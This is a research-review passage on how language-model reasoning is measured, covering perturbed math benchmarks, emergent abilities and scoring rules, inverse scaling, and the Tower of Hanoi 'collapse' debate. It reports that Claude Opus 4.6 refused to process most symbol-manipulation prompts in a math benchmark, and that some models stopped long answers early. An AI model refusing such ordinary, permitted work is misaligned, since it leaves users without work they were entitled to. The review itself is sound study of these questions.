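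Luck alone could explain another result that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking, the large variation in a model's score between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9b's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, but a model with a 79% chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 18 points by luck. The real gap was smaller, probably because all 50 sets use the same templates and so contain the same easy and hard problems.

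The decline may still have been real, since 22 of the 25 models scored lower and 100 problems can be too few to detect a small drop. When Ivanova and colleagues combined the results of seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of an overall decline, with a p-value of 0.047 when they used the largest model in each family and 0.078 when they used the smallest.

The altered problems also tend to contain larger numbers. Apple's template for the toy problem sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can never reproduce the original 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in plain addition, and used this to estimate how often they would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82% with Apple's ranges and 87% with smaller numbers. That gap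 is nearly as large as the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated gap was under one point.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so each answer should not be treated as a weighted coin toss. They also deny that arithmetic errors explain the drops in score. When Gemma2-9b-it wrote out its solutions, 98.9% of its calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but its score fell by eight.

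Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, and their results support parts of both positions. They compared each original problem with its own variants, which is a more sensitive test than comparing two averages. They found a significant change in eight models, but not in Gemma-7b, which had the suspicious entry in Apple's table. They also confirmed that GSM-Symbolic uses larger numbers than GSM8K. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

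The remaining drops seem to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the solved examples listed the known quantities before the solution, which suggests that the model had been losing track of them. For Gemma-2-9b and the mathematics model Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. Apple's hypothesis may therefore be right about these two small models, but the results don't show that it holds for language models in general.

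### Sentences that may not be irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems. Neither chance nor large numbers in the problems can explain the drop.

One of Apple's experiments fits badly with its explanation that models copy the steps of similar examples. The prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant sentence. A model that copied steps should have found this easy, because the right steps were there eight times. Most models did no better than before, although a few weaker ones improved a lot. The failure therefore looks like poor pattern matching as much as poor reasoning.

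Another possibility is that the models treated the extra sentence as relevant because people normally mention things that matter. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on expecting this of each other. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) makes the related point that mathematics written by people is a form of communication.

In one of Apple's examples, buyers plan to donate three of their ten loaves of sourdough and two of their ten muffins, and the question is how much more the ten loaves cost than the ten muffins. The official answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left the donated items out of the comparison. The question is odd enough that this reading is defensible. The kiwi problem is different, because the small kiwis still count as kiwis. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so nobody outside the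 company can count how many problems are of each kind.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to rebuild Apple's set of problems with distracting sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable distracting sentences, following Apple's published examples. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was irrelevant and accepted 117. It rejected a sentence saying that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", since this could well change his total. It accepted a sentence about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order.

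With all 945 sentences, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops like those in the Apple paper. With the 117, each lost at most two points, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o was the same 2024 version that had lost more than 30 points on Apple's set, so the choice of sentences must explain most of the difference, rather than progress in the models.

The filter may have been too generous to the models, though. A sentence that misleads one language model may also seem ambiguous to another, so GPT-5.5 could have removed fair but difficult problems along with unfair ones. When a second model, Opus, judged the sentences, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero. Human judges would give a better answer, particularly if they solved the problems without knowing which sentence had been added.

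### Scores of newer models

By 2025, the leading models had lost most of their sensitivity to new names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models or reasoning settings on GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus. GSM-Plus mixes several kinds of change, including rewording, distracting sentences and different arithmetic. The table shows how many points five of the 14 lost compared with GSM8K.

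| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The published figures imply that GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 96% on GSM-Symbolic. The benchmark still uses larger numbers than the original problems, so even these small losses need not be failures of reasoning.

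Singh and colleagues also wrote their own variants, which keep the calculation but change the story, for example from a plague to a rumor. The models scored an average of 4.0 points lower on the variants based on GSM8K and 13.5 points lower on those based on GSM-Plus. However, the researchers had first tried the variants on three other models and removed many that all three solved. This filtering favored harder problems, as it did in αNLI, so 13.5 points is an overestimate of the effect of an ordinary change of story.

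Some reasoning models still do worse when a problem contains irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bengali, such details lowered the scores of small reasoning models such as Qwen 3-8B by 14 to 20 points. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse on a set of 60 problems as the number of irrelevant details rose from one to four. Models have had less training in Bengali than in English, so it is uncertain how far either study's results apply to English.

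For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from harder mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in 13 ways, some of which scrambled the layout of the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and automatic scoring would count those refusals as failures of mathematical ability.

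None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Given their proofs and puzzle scores, these models are unlikely to have trouble with school arithmetic. A stray sentence about small kiwis might still mislead them, because Opus 4.6 handled the arithmetic well but used many of the details that the test's designers wanted it to ignore.

### What a lower score is evidence of

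If the original and altered problems are equally hard, a lower score on the altered set shows that the model is sensitive to the change. If the altered set is also new, memorization is a likely cause. Some wrong answers are stronger evidence of memorization than a lower score. Singh and colleagues found faulty variants in which a number had changed but several models still gave the answer to the original problem, as if someone had answered "14" to the question about Omar.

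A drop in score does not show that a model isn't reasoning. Gemma2-9b-it lost eight points on GSM-Symbolic but still solved 79% of the problems, whose answers it could not just have remembered. Any account of how it works has to explain those successes too. An unchanged score would not settle the question either, because a model might have learned a reliable procedure for each type of school problem, which would still work when the names changed.

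People make similar mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which irrelevant information disrupted the arithmetic of inattentive children and intruded on the working memory of poor problem solvers. People don't usually take such errors as proof that a child cannot reason. How often an ordinary adult would subtract the small kiwis is unknown, because Mirzadeh and colleagues gave their problems only to models. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, found no comprehensive comparison of how models and students solve word problems.

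In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) examined how Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of computation, solves such problems internally. They found signs that the model first drops the details of the story, then chooses the operations, fills in the numbers and finally calculates. By layer 22, for example, they could no longer recover names from the model's internal state just before its answer. This fits Apple's finding that new names matter less than new numbers.

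Qu and Gomes investigated where in the model distracting sentences cause errors by pairing each one with a harmless sentence that contained the same number. When the model failed only with the distracting sentence, they replaced its internal representation of that problem with its representation of the harmless version. This restored the right answer when done before layer 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36. The errors therefore arise between those layers, while the model is choosing its operations. Doubling the output of 134 components in those layers corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a random selection of components elsewhere.

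Qu and Gomes conclude that one stage fails while the rest stay intact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only matches surface patterns. But their experiment can't separate mistakes from reasonable misreadings. A model that wrongly subtracts the small kiwis and one that sensibly allows for donated bread would both depart from the expected solution when choosing what to calculate.

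## Abilities that appear as models grow

Many reported failures come from small models, which are cheap to run and easy to inspect. In the Apple study, for example, Gemma2-9b-it lost eight points when the names and numbers changed, while GPT-4o lost almost nothing. A small model's failure can be a poor guide to what a larger one will do. On some tasks, every model below a certain size does no better than guessing, but a larger model of the same design succeeds. On others, scores fall as models grow, then recover as they grow further.

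### From near zero to 80%

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays flat at chance level up to some threshold and then climbs. Extending the flat part of the line would not predict the climb.

Arithmetic in GPT-3 is a clear example of an ability that appears as models grow. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives scores for all of them. The table shows scores for the five largest, each given 50 solved sums in the prompt.

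| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100.0% | 80.4% |

The largest model got four in five three-digit addition problems right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same amount of text, did so poorly that a researcher with access only to it could reasonably have concluded that language models can't add three-digit numbers.

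TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shows a similar jump in its multiple-choice format. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20% above chance. GPT-3 did not beat chance at any size, but the test's makers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, much as αNLI's makers had done with BERT.

A third case shows how a failure can lead to a wrong explanation. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "outfitter" in a sentence about a safari and another about buying boots. Given one solved example, even the largest GPT-3 scored at chance. Its developers suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, which predicts each word only from the words before it, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in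 both directions. Google's PaLM, which also predicts from left to right, later beat chance when it reached 540 billion parameters, so a larger model was enough without the new design.

### What the scoring rule contributes

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric, not from a sudden change in the model. If an addition problem earns credit only when every digit of the answer is right, a model that gets more digits right as it grows will seem to make no progress until it gets them all.

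The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose an answer takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on up to

**chance that the whole answer is right = pⁿ**

For an answer with 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
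|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12.2% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 66.8% |

Most of the gain in the score for whole answers comes when per-step accuracy is already high. Raising that accuracy from 80% to 81% adds only 0.3 points to the score, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15. If the scoring rule gave credit for each correct step, the score would rise in a straight line with per-step accuracy and show no jump.

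When Schaeffer and his colleagues applied such a rule to addition, they found that larger models predicted more accurate sequences of digits, Quanta Magazine reported in 2024. Wei and colleagues had already found that, even on six tasks where small models scored near chance, models assigned a higher probability to the right answer as they grew.

By this argument, a score near zero can hide steady progress, and early signs of an ability may be easier to find by measuring the accuracy of each step or the probability of the right answer. But the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. An accountant has little use for a total with one wrong digit, so a rise from 1% to 67% changes what the model is good for.

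The formula is also a simplification, because steps differ in difficulty and errors tend to cluster. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were "key" to a model's performance. At that rate, an answer of 200 tokens would have about 18 key tokens. A model that was 98% accurate on each of these and made no other mistakes would get 70% of answers right, compared with 2% if it were 98% accurate on each of the 200 tokens. To see the effect of clustering, suppose a model knows the method for 80% of problems and gets every step right on those, but gets every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy would be 80% per step and also 80% for whole answers, far above the 1.2% in the table. The same problem arises with long lists of moves, which the next section covers.

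GPT-3's scores don't fit a perfectly smooth trend either. Treating the answer to each three-digit addition problem as three independent digits gives an accuracy per digit of about 20% at 2.7 billion parameters, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This rise is much gentler than the one in the table, but it still steepens after 6.7 billion. The figures are rough because carrying makes the digits depend on one another and many of the answers have four digits.

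### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

Wei and colleagues had already objected that jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests such as TruthfulQA, where each question has only one answer to get right, so errors can't compound. The scoring rule could still explain these jumps, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its first choice. The probability of that option might have been rising smoothly all along.

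*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Instead of accuracy, it used the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. Both measures still showed a turning point when the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

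A smooth curve can also be misleading, because a measure can improve steadily without reflecting much of the ability being tested. Schaeffer and his colleagues used token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a model's answer into the correct one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried this measure on a word-unscrambling task and found that it hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to whether the model found the word.

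Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that sudden jumps in ability can come from luck, a cause that both sides had mostly overlooked. Training starts from random numbers, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from hundreds of different starting points on addition problems with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share in the successful group grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would see a sudden jump when a network happened to land in that group.

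The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. Copies of a real language model also split into two groups. The researchers reset the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher.

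Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each saved at many points. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence that has started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also usually learned it earlier in training.

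Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply. At the same moment, several attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use, began selecting the right ones. The researchers then copied these attention patterns from the first saved version that could do the task into the version saved just before it, which gave the earlier version most of the missing ability. This is strong evidence of a sudden internal change, although the tasks were narrow and the models were tiny by current standards.

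The jumps therefore seem to have more than one cause. Exact-match scoring makes gradual progress look sudden on long answers, and some abilities also appear abruptly in an individual model, at a size that depends partly on luck. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

### Larger models that did worse

In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The organizers received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes, all third prizes. They checked the trends on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that the entrants could not use. Human workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so faulty answer keys don't explain the results.

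In one winning task, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new meaning. Larger models were more likely to stick to the usual meaning, perhaps because they had learned it more thoroughly. In another, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model can therefore answer incorrectly if it judges the bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

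The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on PaLM with the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
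|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a bet by its odds | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Modus tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Using a redefined symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

Six of the 11 tasks had a U-shaped trend, in which scores fell and then recovered. A seventh improved at every size, and the other four still got worse overall. This study first appeared in November 2022, the same year as the contest's first results. McKenzie and colleagues included the PaLM results in their full paper, published in June 2023, and warned that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

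Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each U-shaped task contains an easier task that distracts from the real one. In their account, the smallest model can do neither task with the bets, so it guesses. A medium-sized model answers according to who won, so it does worse than guessing. The largest works out the odds and ignores the outcome. The scores fit this explanation, but the researchers call it speculative and did not test it.

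The drop in modus tollens scores probably reflects a change in the model's default answer. Modus tollens is the deduction "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". Scores of exactly 100% and 0% suggest that every question had the same right answer and that the two smaller models each gave one answer throughout. If so, the smallest PaLM understood the logic no better than the next smallest.

The trend on TruthfulQA also reversed. In early results, larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, but the largest Gopher model later beat chance on a multiple-choice version. In 2024, Badshah and Sajjad found that the larger Llama 2 and Mistral models were more truthful than the smaller ones, though on a small sample. They also found exceptions to the benefit of size, such as Mixtral 8×7B doing slightly worse than the smaller Mistral 7B on a hard test of spatial reasoning.

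### Causes other than size

Even in 2022, size did not fully determine which models succeeded. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while two larger models, Google's earlier LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), did not. PaLM may have had better training data, but the models differed in too many ways to be sure. A controlled comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest as similar as possible.

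A model can score at chance because it has not trained on enough text. Madaan and colleagues, who found that scores on αNLI were close to their ceiling at 70 billion parameters, also tracked scores during pretraining. After two trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on three of their five language-inference tests. The published Llama 3.1 model of the same size and design, which had trained on much more text, did better.

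To test chain-of-thought prompting, Wei, Kim and colleagues prompted PaLM with one solved example, then with the same example and its reasoning written out. The table shows the effect on two model sizes.

| Task and model | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens, 8 billion parameters | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| Questions containing "not", 540 billion | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Choosing the more useful fact, 540 billion | 47.5% | 83.4% |
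| Rounding to significant figures, 540 billion | 72.8% | 32.5% |

On modus tollens, the prompt helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. The comparison is less direct because the scoring also changed. The researchers took the option the model rated as more probable when it answered without reasoning, but required it to write the answer in the right form when it reasoned. The second method should make it harder to score well, so the change in scoring can't easily explain the gains, but it may explain part of the loss on rounding. Results for the newer models in *AbductionBench* were also mixed.

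The easiest way to see the effect of reinforcement learning is to test the same model before and after training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained a base model on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding, and rewarded correct answers and following a set format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had the same number of parameters, but the average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The competition had only 30 problems, but the 95% intervals (7–32% and 53–84%) don't overlap.

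This training might have taught the model new methods or made it more reliable with methods it already used occasionally. The second is plausible because GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved more than twice as many zebra puzzles when it had 128 attempts and any correct one counted. R1-Zero also learned to write longer answers, so some of its gain came from extra computation while answering.

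DeepSeek measured how much extra computation could improve R1-Zero's score without further training. When the model answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, its score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. More recently, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness. The extra effort made little difference with the harness that preserved the model's reasoning, because scores were already near the maximum.

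Models can also become less accurate as they use more computation to answer, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed to produce this effect. On many tasks where larger models once did worse, accuracy rose again in still larger models, so these results may not last either.

### What can be forecast

Forecasts work best for quantities that average over many small predictions. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) studies models that reason by generating a series of images. It measured the error per step in models with 7.6 million to 130 million parameters and found that, on text tasks, the error followed

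**error ∝ N^(−0.36)**

where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling in size therefore cuts the error by about 22%. The formula predicted the error of a model with 458 million parameters to within 2%, and a similar formula for tracing curves was off by 8%. Both forecasts reached only three and a half times beyond the largest model used to make them.

Scores on whole benchmarks can be fairly predictable too. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. Estimates based on older models held well for newer ones on four benchmarks, but in mathematics, newer models kept reaching higher scores with the same pretraining computation.

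Better training after pretraining would explain that exception, and R1-Zero's gains were in mathematics too. But the data are observational, so leaked test questions could also have contributed.

Scores on single tasks are much harder to forecast. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which models' overall error fell smoothly with size, while scores on individual tasks often changed abruptly. A forecaster who knows the overall error still has to work out how it translates into complete answers. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the outcome also depends partly on the random start of the training run, so a forecaster could at most give a probability that a model of a certain size will succeed.

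Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that some abilities might never appear however large models became, and listed chess and challenging mathematics among the tasks still out of reach. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, but they combine large models with reinforcement learning and long computation, so size alone doesn't explain those proofs. On the ARC puzzles, years of growth in base models improved scores only a little, and the large gains came from other changes.

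A chance-level score alone doesn't show whether a larger model would succeed, whether the same model would with a better prompt or more time, or whether neither would help. Testing several sizes from one model family, each with and without extra time to reason, would at least separate the first two possibilities.

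## Long puzzles and the claim that reasoning collapses

Researchers can also keep the model the same and make the problem bigger. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They found that reasoning models solved nearly every small puzzle but no large ones. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some of them had also built GSM-Symbolic, the set of altered school problems.

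The paper got wide press coverage, and a published comment soon argued that the experiments were at fault. The comment was right about one of the puzzles and mostly wrong about another.

### Four puzzles of adjustable length

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks need seven moves and ten need 1,023.

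The other puzzles grow more slowly:

- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other color. They can't move backward. With four checkers of each color, this takes 24 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
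- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and can move only the top block of a stack.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. They also tested the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. For each puzzle size, they analyzed 25 answers.

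### Accuracy and effort as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they wrote less. Claude's reasoning mode often found the right solution to an easy puzzle early, then kept trying wrong ones. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on large ones.

The size at which this happened varied greatly from puzzle to puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, most of them failed with only three pairs of people, which takes 11 crossings.

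The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles got bigger, but only up to a point. As accuracy approached zero, the reasoning got shorter, most of all in o3-mini and least in Claude, even though most answers were far below the length limit.

Finally, the researchers put a solution procedure in the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

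### How small slips add up

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the pⁿ formula from the last section gives its chance of listing every move correctly. The third column of the table shows the results.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 35.9% | 8.9% |
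| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 0.6% |

This imaginary model does well at eight disks and almost always fails at 12, although it is equally careful at every step.

The calculation ignores that real errors come in clusters, that a model can stop early or recover from a legal but unhelpful move, and that the error rate can change with the size of the puzzle. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move at around move 100, which suggests an accuracy of about 99% per move. At that rate it would complete the five-disk puzzle without an error only 73% of the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. With 12 disks, it sometimes went wrong before move 50.

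Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data poorly. They propose that a model makes small errors in selecting the relevant earlier tokens from many similar ones. These errors build up over a long task, and the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it becomes

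**accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))**

where c is the length of the task. The last column of the table uses this version, with the number of moves as the length and r set so that the two columns agree at eight disks. Accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then falls much faster.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted many of the results closely but failed completely in one case. A good fit shows that a steep fall in accuracy can come from one steady process, without a point at which reasoning breaks down. It doesn't prove that their mechanism is right, since other formulas with two adjustable numbers might fit a smooth decline too.

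In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues conclude that random sampling was not the main cause of the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. The researchers removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1 by setting its "temperature" to zero. The model then failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random sampling.

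The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With random sampling turned off, a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, and Apple's prompt for eight disks was always the same. The score of zero therefore amounts to little more than one failed attempt, which a model with an 18% success rate would produce 82% of the time. Turning off random sampling also doesn't remove the error Raju and Netrapalli describe, which in their account arises earlier, when the model works out which token is most probable.

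### Whether the models ran out of room

The published comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first objection is that the longest Hanoi answers could not fit within the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's revised paper omits Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

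The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. An early version of the comment gave about seven disks as the largest puzzle that would fit, based on the mistaken assumption that models would rewrite the whole list at each step. Lawsen accepts that accuracy fell well before the limit and argues that models cut their answers short. In an informal replication, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

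Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move usually came long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, so those answers went wrong while the models still had plenty of room to write more.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by splitting the puzzle up. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is evidence against output length as the main cause, although with ten attempts per size, even a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. The failures could still come from accumulated errors, because solving the eight-disk puzzle still required all 255 moves to be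 correct.

The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked less well, and the copies began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

Some models do give up because they expect the answer to be too long. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues call this "context anxiety" in *Lost in Context* (2026). They gave six reasoning models Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and used a language model to look for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. The table shows the share of each model's failures that they attributed to context anxiety.

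| Model | Failures attributed to worry about length |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The two models at the top are the ones Apple studied most closely, so worry about length may explain part of their shrinking effort. The shares are rough because the judging model, compared with human readers, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the answers without remarks about length and missed about a fifth of those with them. The worry was sometimes justified. By the researchers' own figures, a Claude model uses about 25 tokens per move in their format, so a 12-disk answer needs about 102,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000.

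A training experiment suggests that the worry is not always what causes the failure. Igbinedion and colleagues trained the small model GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such remarks. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two puzzles in 30, up from one. For this model at least, something else was usually wrong as well.

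### Crossings with no solution

Lawsen's second objection invalidates part of the data. Apple used a boat that holds three people whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more. The models scored zero on these unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen adds that they were marked down for correctly recognizing that no solution existed, but the comment includes no answers in which a model did so.

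The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their main finding stands because most of the models failed from three pairs onward. This is their best reply to the critics, because a model that got 99.9% of moves right would complete the 11 crossings of a three-pair puzzle 99% of the time, so neither rare slips nor the length of the answer can explain the failure. Claude's first error often came around the fourth crossing. In one attempt with only two pairs, it treated a legal position as against the rules.

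The paper suggests that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training. That may be true, but not all reasoning models of 2025 failed on them. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, it had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for its two-pair and three-pair puzzles. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

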